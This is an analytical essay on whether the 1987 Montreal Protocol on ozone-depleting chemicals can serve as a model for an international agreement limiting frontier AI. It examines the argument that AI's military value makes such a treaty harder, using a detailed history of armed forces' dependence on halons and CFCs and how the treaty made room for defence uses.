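# Military and strategic value: why an ozone-style treaty is harder to reach for AI

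## The ozone treaty and the case that AI is different

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty adopted in September 1987. Under it, states first limited and later stopped producing a group of industrial chemicals that were destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Since at least 2023, writers on AI policy have cited the treaty as a precedent for an agreement to limit the most capable AI systems. A common reply is that the precedent does not apply, because refrigerants and fire extinguishers gave no state power over another, whereas the governments that lead in AI see AI as a source of national power.

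### The chemicals and the damage

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, blow plastic foam, propel the contents of spray cans and clean electronic parts. Halons are related compounds that contain bromine and put out fires where water would do harm, such as in aircraft and computer rooms. Benedick, who had been the treaty's chief American negotiator, recalled in testimony to a Senate committee that both had seemed ideal because they were stable, non-toxic, non-flammable and fairly cheap (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

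CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. Most gases break down or wash out in rain before they get very high. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere intact and stay there for decades, until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A year earlier Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, had theorised that free chlorine at that height would set off a chain reaction. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, gives it up in a further reaction, and is then free to attack another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands. Bromine from halons acts in much the same way and destroys more ozone per atom.

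Ozone makes up less than a millionth of the atmosphere, but it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation known as UV-B, which damages DNA and can cause cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. Models at the time had not predicted this. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen for decades from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect, and ozone began to collapse only once chlorine passed about two parts per billion.

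While governments negotiated, most scientists still treated this "ozone hole" as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Firm evidence that CFCs and halons were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Benedick calls the treaty preventive because states accepted real and immediate costs to avert a danger that was still theoretical.

### What the Protocol required

The Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty, had committed states to cooperate on the ozone layer but did not require them to cut anything. The Montreal Protocol added obligations covering five CFCs and three halons. Parties had to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels, then reduce them in stages to half those levels by the end of the 1990s. They only had to freeze halons. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a state could not meet its target by shutting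 factories and buying abroad.

As the evidence grew stronger, the parties turned these cuts into a phase-out. Industrialised countries agreed to stop producing halons by the start of 1994 and CFCs by the start of 1996, apart from exempted uses, with later deadlines for developing countries. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than ninety.

People who hold the treaty up as a model usually have its machinery in mind. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from a Washington think tank, describes most of the parts that make up what can be called the ozone template:

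- Parties cut production and consumption of each group of chemicals by fixed steps on fixed dates.
- They restrict trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty, which makes staying outside costly.
- Panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts report to the parties before each review of the controls, at least once every four years.
- The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification.
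- Poorer states get later deadlines, along with technology and money from a Multilateral Fund that had received $5 billion by November 2023.
- Exemptions allow some production to continue for uses that the parties accept as essential or critical.

Compliance checks are mild. Each state reports its own figures every year, and a committee of ten parties names those that fall short and helps them catch up. Outsiders can sometimes detect a breach by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a CFC that the treaty had banned since 2010, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production in China.

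### The proposal to treat AI the same way

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can afford. Some researchers think these systems could soon escape human control or help people carry out mass killing, and they want states to agree on limits before that happens.

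One such plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would place the most advanced research inside a single international body and forbid it elsewhere. It cites the phase-out of CFCs as a case where governments acted together against a shared threat. A milder scheme would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how states might raise such a cap in steps as the risks came under control. This would roughly reverse the ozone schedule, whose limits tightened over time.

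Finke surveyed the ozone treaty alongside nuclear, naval and biological arms agreements, arguing that both sorts of precedent are needed because AI might kill on an enormous scale, as nuclear and biological weapons might, and because restricting it means giving up short-term economic benefits, as with a polluting industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious about the parallel. It attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries, but notes that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

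### The objection in six premises

The reply that AI is different often takes up no more than a sentence. Spelled out, it contains six claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Ozone-depleting substances gave no state a military advantage.
2. The leading state, the United States, wanted a treaty.
3. AI has great military and strategic value, or governments believe that it has.
4. Where such value is at stake, states fear that a rival will gain more than they do from an agreement, or will cheat undetected.
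5. Limiting AI is therefore a problem of arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on the making, holding or use of militarily useful things.
6. The ozone template does not work for arms control.

If all six premises hold, the ozone template will not work for AI. The conclusion needs only premises 5 and 6. Premises 3 and 4 support premise 5, and premises 1 and 2 explain why a treaty was possible in 1987 under conditions that supposedly no longer hold. Premises 1 and 2 still matter, because if ozone-depleting substances did confer an advantage, or if the United States came round to the treaty only late and for reasons that could recur, then the template has already worked under harder conditions than the objection allows. That would make premise 6 more difficult to defend.

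Premise 3 has a second clause because governments act on what they believe. An agreement can fail because negotiators expect an advantage, even if that advantage would never have materialised.

### Military use, military advantage and strategic value

Writers on both sides tend to run three things together under the word "strategic", and the premises cannot be tested until they are apart.

Something has a military use if armed forces use it, whether or not it gives them an advantage. For example, Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call the M240 machine gun essential equipment for infantry platoons and armoured vehicles. But most nations can easily build or buy such guns, so they give one modern army little advantage over another.

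Something gives a country a military advantage when having more of it, or a better version, than a rival changes what each can do to the other by force. Stealth fighters do this because an air force that has them can reach targets that a rival without them cannot. Such a lead can last because much of the knowledge needed to build the aircraft has accumulated inside organisations. Ding and Dafoe point out that a rival cannot get this knowledge by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers.

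Strategic value is broader still, covering everything a thing contributes to national power, including economic, scientific and intelligence strength. American railways had great strategic value between 1850 and 1890. They let workers move, allowed factories to grow and carried food to distant markets, which would have strengthened the country even if the army had never used the railways.

Ding and Dafoe themselves use "strategic" in a narrower sense, to pick out the assets that need attention from the top of government. They express it as a product:

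*Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality covers the benefits and harms that private firms or individual military services leave out of their own calculations. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects fall on one nation and not on its rivals. Because the three terms are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the product zero. Machine guns are important, but they produce no externality that a government needs to correct. Aircraft engines have all three. In their table of examples, Ding and Dafoe list ozone as important and as having externalities, but give it a zero for rivalry between nations. The entry presumably refers to the ozone layer, which protects all states. It fits the intuition behind premise 1 but does not establish anything about the chemicals.

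Premise 1 concerns only military advantage. Evidence that armed forces depended on CFCs and halons would show that these chemicals had a military use, but the premise could still be true.

### Who makes the argument

The premises come from different writers, some of whom are not concerned with ozone. The main source for premise 2 is Benedick, who describes an American delegation seeking controls against resistance from the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union, and a late dispute within the American administration.

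McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, state premises 3 and 4 most bluntly. They oppose any binding international limit on American AI. "Technological dominance is a key component of America's national security," they write, and they expect that rivals would use a period of American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They say that nations under threat "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" in treaties on earlier dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. They present this as a general lesson of the Cold War without examining each treaty, so it is better evidence of what opponents of an AI treaty fear than of how often states have cheated. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, raises the same suspicion about China, comparing its conduct under a future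 AI agreement with Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. It also argues that a country that is behind gains by slowing everyone else down.

Supporters of international rules see the same obstacle. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) want several overlapping institutions for AI but warn that the major powers' competition for geopolitical and economic rewards will work against all of them.

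In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) makes the fear of undetected cheating more exact by modelling a pause between two AI powers. Gan assumes a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is now less and less to copy. That gives the leader some time to notice and respond. But both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after two years would catch up in under six months. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives a state a reason to distrust an agreement that its rival has so far kept. Gan nevertheless counts the Montreal Protocol among the cases that show rivals can agree, and asks what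 terms a pause would need.

Discussions of premise 5 usually start with Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that "States will be resistant to regulating a weapon with high military value". They add that this holds even for weapons capable of great harm, although states are more willing to regulate a weapon they perceive as horrible. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI may be harder to limit than weapons have been. The value of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was mainly military, so governments could restrict them and leave most of the related civilian industry alone. With AI, firms and economies would keep racing even if military rivalry ended, and armed forces would still have their own reasons to continue if firms agreed to stop.

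In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty against AI that far exceeds human ability, Scher cites the Montreal Protocol in support, then lists how AI differs. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Protocol, while the stock of a single chipmaker, Nvidia, was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The first figure measures a market and the second the value investors put on a company, but few people would dispute that far more money now depends on AI. Scher also questions whether superintelligence would benefit the state that built it in the way that nuclear weapons do. This challenges premise 3, even though he accepts that the perceived stakes are very high.

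Of the six premises, writers give the least argument for premise 6. Those who hold it tend to infer from the rivalry that the ozone model would fail, without asking whether its trade restrictions, expert panels and exemptions would all fail for the same reason.

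## What armed forces used ozone-depleting chemicals for

Premise 1 holds that ozone-depleting substances gave no state a military advantage. This needs defending because armed forces used large amounts of them. The fullest public count is in *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal spending for Congress. The US Defense Department bought over 16 million pounds of these chemicals in 1990. It had reported about 12 million pounds for 1989, but that figure left out methyl chloroform, a solvent for removing grease.

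Much of the armed forces' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was for ordinary jobs such as cooling buildings. McCarson and Tapscott (1995), in *Impact to USAF from National and International Restrictions*, a study for the US Air Force, judged most military uses comparable to civilian ones. They also listed some uses that were unique to the armed forces and essential to their mission. Those are the uses that test whether military value makes a treaty harder to reach.

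### Putting out fires

Halons were the ozone-depleting chemicals most directly involved in combat. Halon 1301 is a gas that floods a whole compartment. Halon 1211 leaves the nozzle as a stream of liquid, so it works well in portable extinguishers like those the US Navy kept on flight lines and aircraft carriers.

The most demanding job was protecting tank crews from fire. *Fires Experienced and Halon 1301 Fire Suppression Systems in Current Weapon Systems* (Finnerty, Peregino and colleagues, 2003), a technical report for the Defense Department, calls fire the most lethal kind of damage to ground vehicles in combat. Burns made up 10.5 per cent of casualties in the heavily mechanised Arab–Israeli War of 1973, compared with 4.6 per cent in Vietnam, according to the medical review *Enteral Resuscitation*.

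The worst of these fires starts when a weapon pierces the armour and passes through a fuel tank. Pressure waves in the fuel squirt it out through the holes as a mist. The weapon then strikes the far wall and throws hot metal fragments back into the compartment, where they ignite the mist. The fireball can fill much of the compartment and force the hatches open, and if the fuel tank has split, a pool of fuel keeps burning. The US Army worked out that a system had to put out the fireball within 250 milliseconds to spare the crew anything worse than first-degree burns and prevent a lasting fire.

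Halon 1301 could do this, often with 100 milliseconds to spare. Because it is a gas, it spreads around the people and equipment between the nozzle and the flames. The crew, who have to stay in the vehicle afterwards, can safely breathe air that contains enough halon to stop the fire.

Halon could not stop an ammunition fire, so the designers of the M1 Abrams, the main American tank, put its shells in separate compartments behind blast doors. Halon also did little against smouldering air filters and burning batteries. These limits help explain why the M1's automatic halon system put out only 61 of 178 peacetime fires by itself between 1988 and mid-1991.

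Aircraft used halon against fires around their engines, and a few also used it inside their fuel tanks. The F-16 fighter could release the gas into the space above the fuel so that a hit would not ignite the vapour. Finnerty and colleagues report that over half of the aircraft losses in combat in Southeast Asia involved fuel fires or explosions, though other damage may have contributed. The US Navy began installing halon on ships in the 1970s after several disastrous fires in machinery rooms. According to the National Academies' *Navy-Specific Issues*, its ships held about 1.4 million pounds of halon 1301 by the mid-1990s, and its aircraft held about a twentieth as much.

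### Cleaning and cooling

The military needed CFC-113 more for building weapons than for using them. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA Seeks Changes in Military's Rules for CFCs* (1989) reported that the US armed forces required contractors to clean electronic circuits with it, and that NATO forces then adopted it too. The makers of guidance systems for two American nuclear missiles, the Peacekeeper and the Small Intercontinental Ballistic Missile, also needed large quantities of CFC-113 and methyl chloroform.

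CFC refrigerants cooled food stores, electronics and weapon systems aboard ships and submarines. One of them, CFC-114, was used almost only in the large chillers on Navy vessels, so the Navy could not count on civilian industry to replace it. In 1991 the Navy wanted $8.1 million for research on alternatives, most of it for refrigerants on ships and submarines, but the president's budget did not include it.

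Procurement rules made it harder for armed forces to stop using these chemicals. Military specifications set the materials and processes that contractors must use, and about 9,600 of them called for ozone-depleting chemicals, some 900 directly and about 8,700 indirectly. GAO found that the Defense Department had revised one of these specifications by September 1991.

These rules reached well beyond the arms industry. In 1988 William Parker, then the Pentagon's top environmental official, said the specifications for soldering and cleaning had become the "de facto world standard" for electronics. American allies shared them under defence pacts, and companies followed them even for civilian products because buyers saw them as a mark of quality.

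Parker's remarks appear in *Operation Ozone Shield* (Siegel 1992), a campaign report that also estimates the military share of American CFC-113 emissions. Of the 100 factories that reported the largest releases in 1989, Siegel identified 26 as military contractors' plants and three as nuclear weapons plants. Together these 29 released 29.5 per cent of the total. He then added the 5.8 million pounds that the armed forces used themselves, assuming all of it escaped into the air, and arrived at about 37 per cent of reported national emissions.

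That may be somewhat high, since his list of military plants includes Eastman Kodak's in Rochester, New York, which also made civilian goods. But the Defense Department attributed an even larger share, "nearly half" of American CFC-113 use in 1986, to the armed forces and their suppliers. The two figures measure different things in different years, but by either one the military was a major customer for the solvent.

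*Military Leadership Spun Off to Civilian Sectors Protects Global Security* (Andersen, Morehouse and colleagues, 2023) goes much further, claiming that in 1987 "every weapon and its support system worldwide" depended on ozone-depleting substances for manufacture, use or service. It adds to the uses above the making of solid rocket motors, which required methyl chloroform. Andersen took part in these events as an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where he was already working in 1989 to change the military's rule on CFC-113. The paper also urges armed forces to repeat on climate change what they did for the ozone layer, which gives Andersen and his colleagues a reason to make the military's role look large.

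The claim about "every weapon" is more plausible than it first sounds because it counts chemicals used in manufacture and servicing, so it would cover almost anything with electronics built to American or NATO rules. "Every" is probably still too strong, and American specifications cannot show what Soviet or Chinese factories used.

### What counted as "mission critical"

The Defense Department asked each service to say which uses it could not do without. A use was "mission critical" if it directly affected the ability to fight or kept combat equipment working. The services read this very differently, as their purchases for 1989 show:

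| Service | CFC purchases called mission critical | Halon purchases called mission critical |
|---|---|---|
| Army | none | 1 per cent |
| Air Force | 23 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Navy | 46 per cent | 91 per cent |

The Army counted only the halon that suppressed explosions in the crew and turret areas of combat vehicles. The Navy counted all refrigeration, cleaning and firefighting aboard its ships and aircraft, including refrigerators for the crew's food. A little over a third of purchases across the Defense Department qualified. An official in the Defense Secretary's office told GAO that nobody had challenged the services' interpretations.

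These percentages are a poor guide to military need. An Army official explained that the Army had kept its list short on purpose, because a broader definition would have made it harder to push units in the field towards alternatives. The list later grew to include the refrigerant CFC-12, for uses that included mobile hospitals, ambulances and food service, according to *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020) on DENIX, a Pentagon environmental website.

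### Dependence without advantage

For the most part, armies needed CFCs and halons as they need machine guns, without gaining a lead from them.

Rival militaries had halon fire extinguishers too. *US Army Ground Vehicle Crew Compartment Halon Replacement Program* (Polyanski, McCormick and Clauson) describes halon systems as widely used in combat vehicles throughout the world. According to *Crew Compartment Halon Replacement Program for Automatic Fire Extinguishing Systems (AFES)* (McCormick and Clauson), halon 1301 was the usual choice for protecting vehicle crews except in the former Soviet bloc. Russian manufacturers relied more on halon 2402, a related chemical that the Protocol also controlled. The treaty therefore covered both sides' fire extinguishers, although it could have hurt whichever side depended on them more.

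Having more halon than a rival did not help much either. Depending on the model, the crew compartment of an American combat vehicle needed between one charge of 7 pounds and two charges of 21 pounds. The systems aimed for a halon concentration of about 5 per cent, and the gas begins to affect people at 7.5 per cent. A larger stock would therefore keep more vehicles supplied for longer without making any of them safer. That could matter in a very long war, and the National Academies' committee considered the risk that a conflict on the scale of Korea or Vietnam would exhaust the Navy's supply. But this is a logistical problem, like keeping an army supplied with fuel and spare parts.

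If a substitute works as well as the original chemical, an army that switches loses no advantage to one that does not. Such substitutes emerged quickly for cleaning electronics. A joint government and industry group began testing alternatives in 1989 and found eight solvents that cleaned at least as well as CFC-113. On new ships, the Navy replaced halon with a different gas in some spaces and a fine water mist in others, and both put out fires at least as well as halon.

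Halon was harder to replace in aircraft engines, where the services chose HFC-125, a gas that took three times the weight to do the same work. A Navy F/A-18 fighter carried only about 6 pounds of halon, so even tripling that would have added little to the aircraft's weight. The Navy avoided the added weight on the next version of the F/A-18 by using a device that burns solid propellant to produce inert gas. Andersen, Morehouse and colleagues say that military performance generally stayed the same or improved after the switch, and the test results support them for these uses.

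### Tank crews before there was a substitute

Combat vehicles are the hardest case for premise 1. *Fire Extinguishing Agents for Protection of Occupied Spaces in Military Ground Vehicles* (Hodges and McCormick, 2010) recounts that by 1982 the Army had fitted the Abrams with its first modern automatic system for protecting a crew from fire. Damage assessments from the 1991 Gulf War reported that such systems had worked. American production of halon 1301, which these systems used, stopped at the end of 1993. The Army's engineers did not recommend replacements for crew compartments until December 1999, so the Army had no approved alternative for about six years.

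During that time, a tank that could put out a fireball had an advantage over one that could not. A treaty that took halon out of American tanks but left it in a rival's would have shifted the balance between them only slightly, because fire protection helps only after a weapon has got through the armour, and halon could not protect a crew whose ammunition was burning.

The Protocol did not have this effect, because it stopped production but let armies use the halon they already held. The advantage also depended heavily on the equipment that detected fires and released the gas. In Army tests in a mock-up of a cluttered crew compartment, about 10 pounds of halon released from three bottles took between 777 and 1,023 milliseconds to put out a fire, far too long to meet the Army's standard. The same weight released from four bottles took between 189 and 268 milliseconds. Any army could buy the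 gas, but spreading it through a crowded compartment in about a fifth of a second required fast sensors, quick valves and well-placed nozzles, which the treaty did not limit.

The substitute did as well as halon in the same tests. Twelve pounds of HFC-227ea gas, mixed with a pound of baking soda and released from four bottles, put the fire out in 173 to 214 milliseconds and left far less acid in the air than halon did. The Army put this mixture into the Stryker, its first new combat vehicle since halon production stopped, and later into several others. Hodges and McCormick call it essentially as effective as halon, although nobody had found an agent that would work in the old equipment without modifications.

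Armies have been slow to give up halon. British rules allow it in the crew compartments of military vehicles until 2040, according to the government's *Critical uses of halons*. In July 2024 nearly all of the US Army's ground vehicles still relied on ozone-depleting agents or gases that strongly warm the climate, according to *GVSC experiments with alternative fire extinguishing agent ground vehicles*, a military news release from DVIDS. McCormick and Clauson explain that the Army kept halon in the Abrams and the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, because it had already paid for the gas in its reserve, and using it up cost less than refitting the vehicles.

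## How the ozone treaty made room for defence uses

The Montreal Protocol contains no general exemption for armed forces. They could accept it mainly because it limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals but let everyone keep using existing stocks.

### The American position in 1987

American officials had defence uses in mind well before the signing. In May 1987 Benedick drafted negotiating guidance for the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body that advised President Reagan. *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, since declassified, recommended covering as many chemicals as possible but treating halons separately because, given their defence uses, "we do not want to go beyond a freeze on them". The Soviet Union had also raised questions about halons, but the Americans expected it to accept them eventually.

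In June the Domestic Policy Council asked Reagan to choose between several ways of cutting CFCs to 20 per cent below their 1986 level by about 1992. Under the first option, the cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. The Defense and Commerce departments supported this option for every CFC on the list except CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, which had defence uses with no available substitute. Reagan initialled the first option, and the Protocol put CFC-113 under the same limits as the other CFCs. The Defense Department and the rest of the council supported a freeze on halons.

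The United States made a concession to military needs on halons but not on CFC-113. Even the freeze on halons was more than many people had expected. In 1986 fire-protection experts could name few substitutes, and every use of halon was commonly considered essential. The National Research Council's *Fire Suppression Substitutes and Alternatives to Halon for U.S. Navy Applications* (1997) recounts this history and explains how opinion changed.

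The trigger was a plan by the National Fire Protection Association, which writes American fire standards, to require a full test discharge of every new halon 1301 system. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that owners would start testing their older systems too. They investigated with the association and found that very little halon was used to fight fires. Later analysis found that firefighting accounted for under 10 per cent of emissions, far less than testing, training and accidental releases. An armed force could therefore cut its emissions a good deal while keeping all its extinguishers.

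In early 1987 the EPA began joint projects with the Defense Department and the Air Force, and the Air Force sent a representative to Montreal to help argue for including halons. Diplomats reasoned that if the military could reduce its use of halons, civilians could too. The National Research Council concludes that without the military's endorsement, the Protocol might not have covered halon production.

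The American delegation would probably have pressed for a freeze even without the air force's support, because the Defense Department had already backed one in June. But the draft treaty did not yet mention halons at that point, and the air force's official support could well have helped persuade more doubtful delegations. The EPA estimated in 1994 that the early end of halon production accounted for at least 15 per cent of the protection that the treaty provides for the ozone layer.

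### Limits on production that leave use free

The treaty accommodated the military largely through its definitions, which measure new supply rather than use. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), "production" means the amount of a chemical that a country makes, minus what it destroys and what it turns entirely into other chemicals. Recycled material does not count. "Consumption" is production adjusted for trade, so an army that refills a tank's fire extinguisher from a cylinder it bought years ago consumes nothing under the treaty.

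This also kept inspectors out of military bases. A limit on use would have been much harder to check, since inspectors would have had to look inside warships and tank depots. In their guidance of May 1987, American officials considered on-site inspection only for factories, and dismissed regular inspections as expensive and probably ineffective because of the large areas involved. They noted that treaties outside arms control traditionally rely on states to honour their obligations. They recommended strong monitoring and reporting, and suggested looking into teams that could investigate alleged violations. Trade rules would at least keep undeclared production off the world market.

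Countries also had some choice about where to make their cuts. The Protocol sets its limits for groups of chemicals, with CFCs in one group and halons in another. A country's "calculated level" for a group is a weighted sum:

*Calculated level = (quantity of first chemical × its weight) + (quantity of second chemical × its weight) + …*

Each weight is the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does compared with the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8. A country could therefore keep 100 tonnes of CFC-113 for cleaning missile electronics by giving up 80 tonnes of CFC-12 elsewhere. It could cut the whole group by 20 per cent without cutting CFC-113, so the Pentagon lost less than it might seem when Reagan declined to exempt the solvent. However, cuts in CFCs would not have allowed the Pentagon extra halon, because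 the two groups had separate limits.

The American government still uses this freedom. A later amendment to the treaty limits hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals but strongly warm the climate. According to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *EPA finalises fire suppression rule for HFC allowances*, the EPA has extended until 2030 a set of allowances reserved for particular uses, including mission-critical military ones. The country must still stay under its overall limit, and other users get what is left.

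None of this helps once the limit reaches zero. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed that industrialised countries would stop making halons by 1994, two years before CFCs. Halons were the first chemicals to be phased out, although American negotiators had earlier wanted only a freeze on them because of their defence uses.

### The essential-use procedure

The same meeting agreed on rules that let some production continue for essential uses. *Decision IV/25*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, counts a use as essential only if health or safety depends on it or it is "critical for the functioning of society", and only if no acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible.

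A use that meets that test qualifies for new production only if the user has also taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks, including recycled material, cannot supply the need. A government that wants an exemption nominates the use at least six months before the parties meet for halons, and nine months before for other chemicals. The treaty's expert panel then recommends how much production to allow and for how long, and the parties decide. The use is reviewed in later reports to determine whether it is still essential.

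The decision does not mention defence. A defence ministry could argue that its work is critical for the functioning of society, but it would still have to show that old stock could not meet its needs. It would also have to explain those needs to an international panel, and this requirement may have made stockpiling more attractive.

The first round, for halon production in 1994, went badly for the applicants. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) compares what governments asked for with what was already available:

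| Chemical | Requested for 1994 | World stock at end of 1993 | Expected from retired equipment in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon 1301 | under 200 tonnes | about 66,000 tonnes | about 5,400 tonnes |
| Halon 1211 | about 85 tonnes | about 69,000 tonnes | about 1,200 tonnes |

The committee recommended no exemptions. It also refused to draw up a list of essential applications, fearing that a list would slow the move away from halon.

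The armed forces of Russia, Sweden, Britain and the United States did not apply for new halon, and neither did any manufacturer of military aircraft. They had decided to rely on halon already in stock. The treaty's panel thought this had helped persuade other users with critical needs to do the same. That is plausible, because an oil company would have struggled to argue that it needed new halon when the US Army did not.

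Military experts also took part in the technical assessments. Major Thomas Morehouse, who later wrote with Andersen about the military's role, co-chaired the panel that assessed halons in 1989. In 2006 the Halons Technical Options Committee listed consulting experts from the US Army, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Defense Supply Center. Their involvement gave the armed forces a chance to argue for their own halon supply, but it also gave the committee access to people who knew which military uses had no substitute. In 1993, at least, it did not lead to a special allowance.

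The parties were more generous about rockets. They let the United States keep making methyl chloroform for the solid rocket motors of the Space Shuttle and the Titan rocket, which launched military satellites. They also let Russia keep using new CFC-113 in its aerospace industry long after the general phase-out. A similar provision applies to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that first replaced CFCs. A 2026 UNEP paper on funding for developing countries notes that the small HCFC allowance those countries have after 2030 covers solvents for making rocket engines, along with servicing old equipment and treating burns.

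### Building a reserve

In the United States, Congress gave the job of collecting existing stock to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for the armed forces. DENIX's *The Ozone Hole and the Montreal Protocol* describes how the agency asked each service in late 1992 to estimate its needs until its weapon systems were modified or retired. The services also had to say how much of this they could cover by handing in halon and CFCs they no longer needed, and how much they would have to buy.

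The reserve opened at a depot in Richmond, Virginia, on 1 January 1994, the first day of the production ban. Each service owns the chemicals in its own account and approves withdrawals from it. The Army refuses to supply chemicals for ordinary uses such as protecting computer rooms and cooling offices, on the grounds that civilians do the same jobs without a military stockpile.

According to the National Research Council, the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force also developed the first practical equipment for recycling halon and were the first organisations in the world to use it. The Navy and Marine Corps then worked with the EPA to train experts from Latin America and the Far East.

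Whether the Army's halon reserve was large enough depended on its equipment plans, which kept changing. In 1993 the Army expected to need halon 1301 until 2020. In 1998 the managers of the Abrams tank, which had used up to 70 per cent of the halon the Army issued each year, extended the tank's service life to 2030, leaving the reserve 400,000 pounds short. After talks in 1999 and 2000, the Army made up the shortfall by agreeing to remove halon from the tank's engine compartments, which the Abrams programme had refused to do in 1997. Further service-life extensions for tanks, other armoured vehicles and helicopters have since moved the date until which the Army expects to need halon to 2050.

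The Army set aside 66,000 pounds of CFC-12 to cool ambulances, but converted the ambulances to another refrigerant by 2007. Both chemicals had substitutes by then, at least in ground vehicles, but refitting the tanks cost far more than converting the ambulances.

The treaty lets its members adopt stricter rules, and European governments did so by restricting use as well as production. The British list of *Critical uses of halons* set a deadline of 2025 for occupied spaces in land-based command and communications centres essential to national security, and 2040 for the crew compartments of military vehicles. Under the European Union's 2010 *Critical uses of halons* rules, whether a military space counts as "normally occupied" depends on who would be there in combat.

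### NATO and the specifications

NATO forces had adopted the American rule on cleaning electronics with CFC-113, but the alliance became one of the main channels for getting rid of the chemical. It officially supported earlier phase-out dates in 1992 and helped its members' armed forces agree to rely on stocks of halon.

In January 1994, weeks after halon production ended, NATO held its second international conference on the military's role in protecting the ozone layer, with Andersen as chairman. Experts from defence ministries pledged to meet the treaty's deadlines and compared methods. They learned that the F-16 fighter could now be built and operated with few or no ozone-depleting solvents. Two American naval aircraft, the F-14 and the A-6, could now be maintained with few ozone-depleting substances. A fighter is full of electronics and precision parts, so the F-16 was good evidence that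 the old specifications had demanded more CFC-113 than the work required.

Congress had meanwhile restricted the specifications directly. From June 1993, new Defense Department contracts could not require the most damaging ozone-depleting substances unless a senior official approved. Previously, contractors had needed permission to avoid these chemicals.

The lessons spread beyond the alliance. UNEP's *Maintaining military readiness by managing ozone depleting substances* (1999) was a guide for armed forces in developing countries. It drew on three international workshops and contributions from militaries in Africa, Asia, the Pacific and Latin America.

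Most of this cooperation took place after the Cold War. The announcement of the 1994 conference also describes plans to help former Warsaw Pact states convert old Soviet bases to civilian use, and Russia decided to rely on its halon stocks in 1993. The treaty itself was a bargain between Cold War rivals, but it required them only to freeze the supply of halons. Their armed forces did not face a complete end to new supplies until the rivalry had eased.

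### How long the halon will last

According to Lieb's *Halon Sustainment*, an article from a fire-safety consultancy, production of halon 1301 ended in developed countries in 1994 and worldwide in 2010. Remaining users draw on a stock that shrinks with every fire, false alarm and leak.

The treaty's experts have estimated several times when this stock will run out. The latest figure, from Maranion, Pizano and Woodcock (2026), in *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, is 2035, give or take four years:

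| Year of estimate | Halon 1301 available for reuse (tonnes) | Probable run-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The earlier estimates seem too optimistic, since the latest possible date has moved 17 years closer. But in 1991 the halon committee forecast that the stock would meet maintenance needs for at least 40 years after production ended. Counted from 1994, that minimum runs to 2034, which may turn out to be about right.

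The world still has around 31,000 tonnes of halon 1301, but most of it is in working systems, and more than half of the total is in Japan. When a system leaks, its owner refills it from the much smaller amount on the market. Armed forces have between 2,250 and 3,300 tonnes installed in equipment and between 992 and 2,616 tonnes in reserve, which together make up roughly 10 to 19 per cent of the world's stock. The range is wide because the experts varied the military figures between scenarios.

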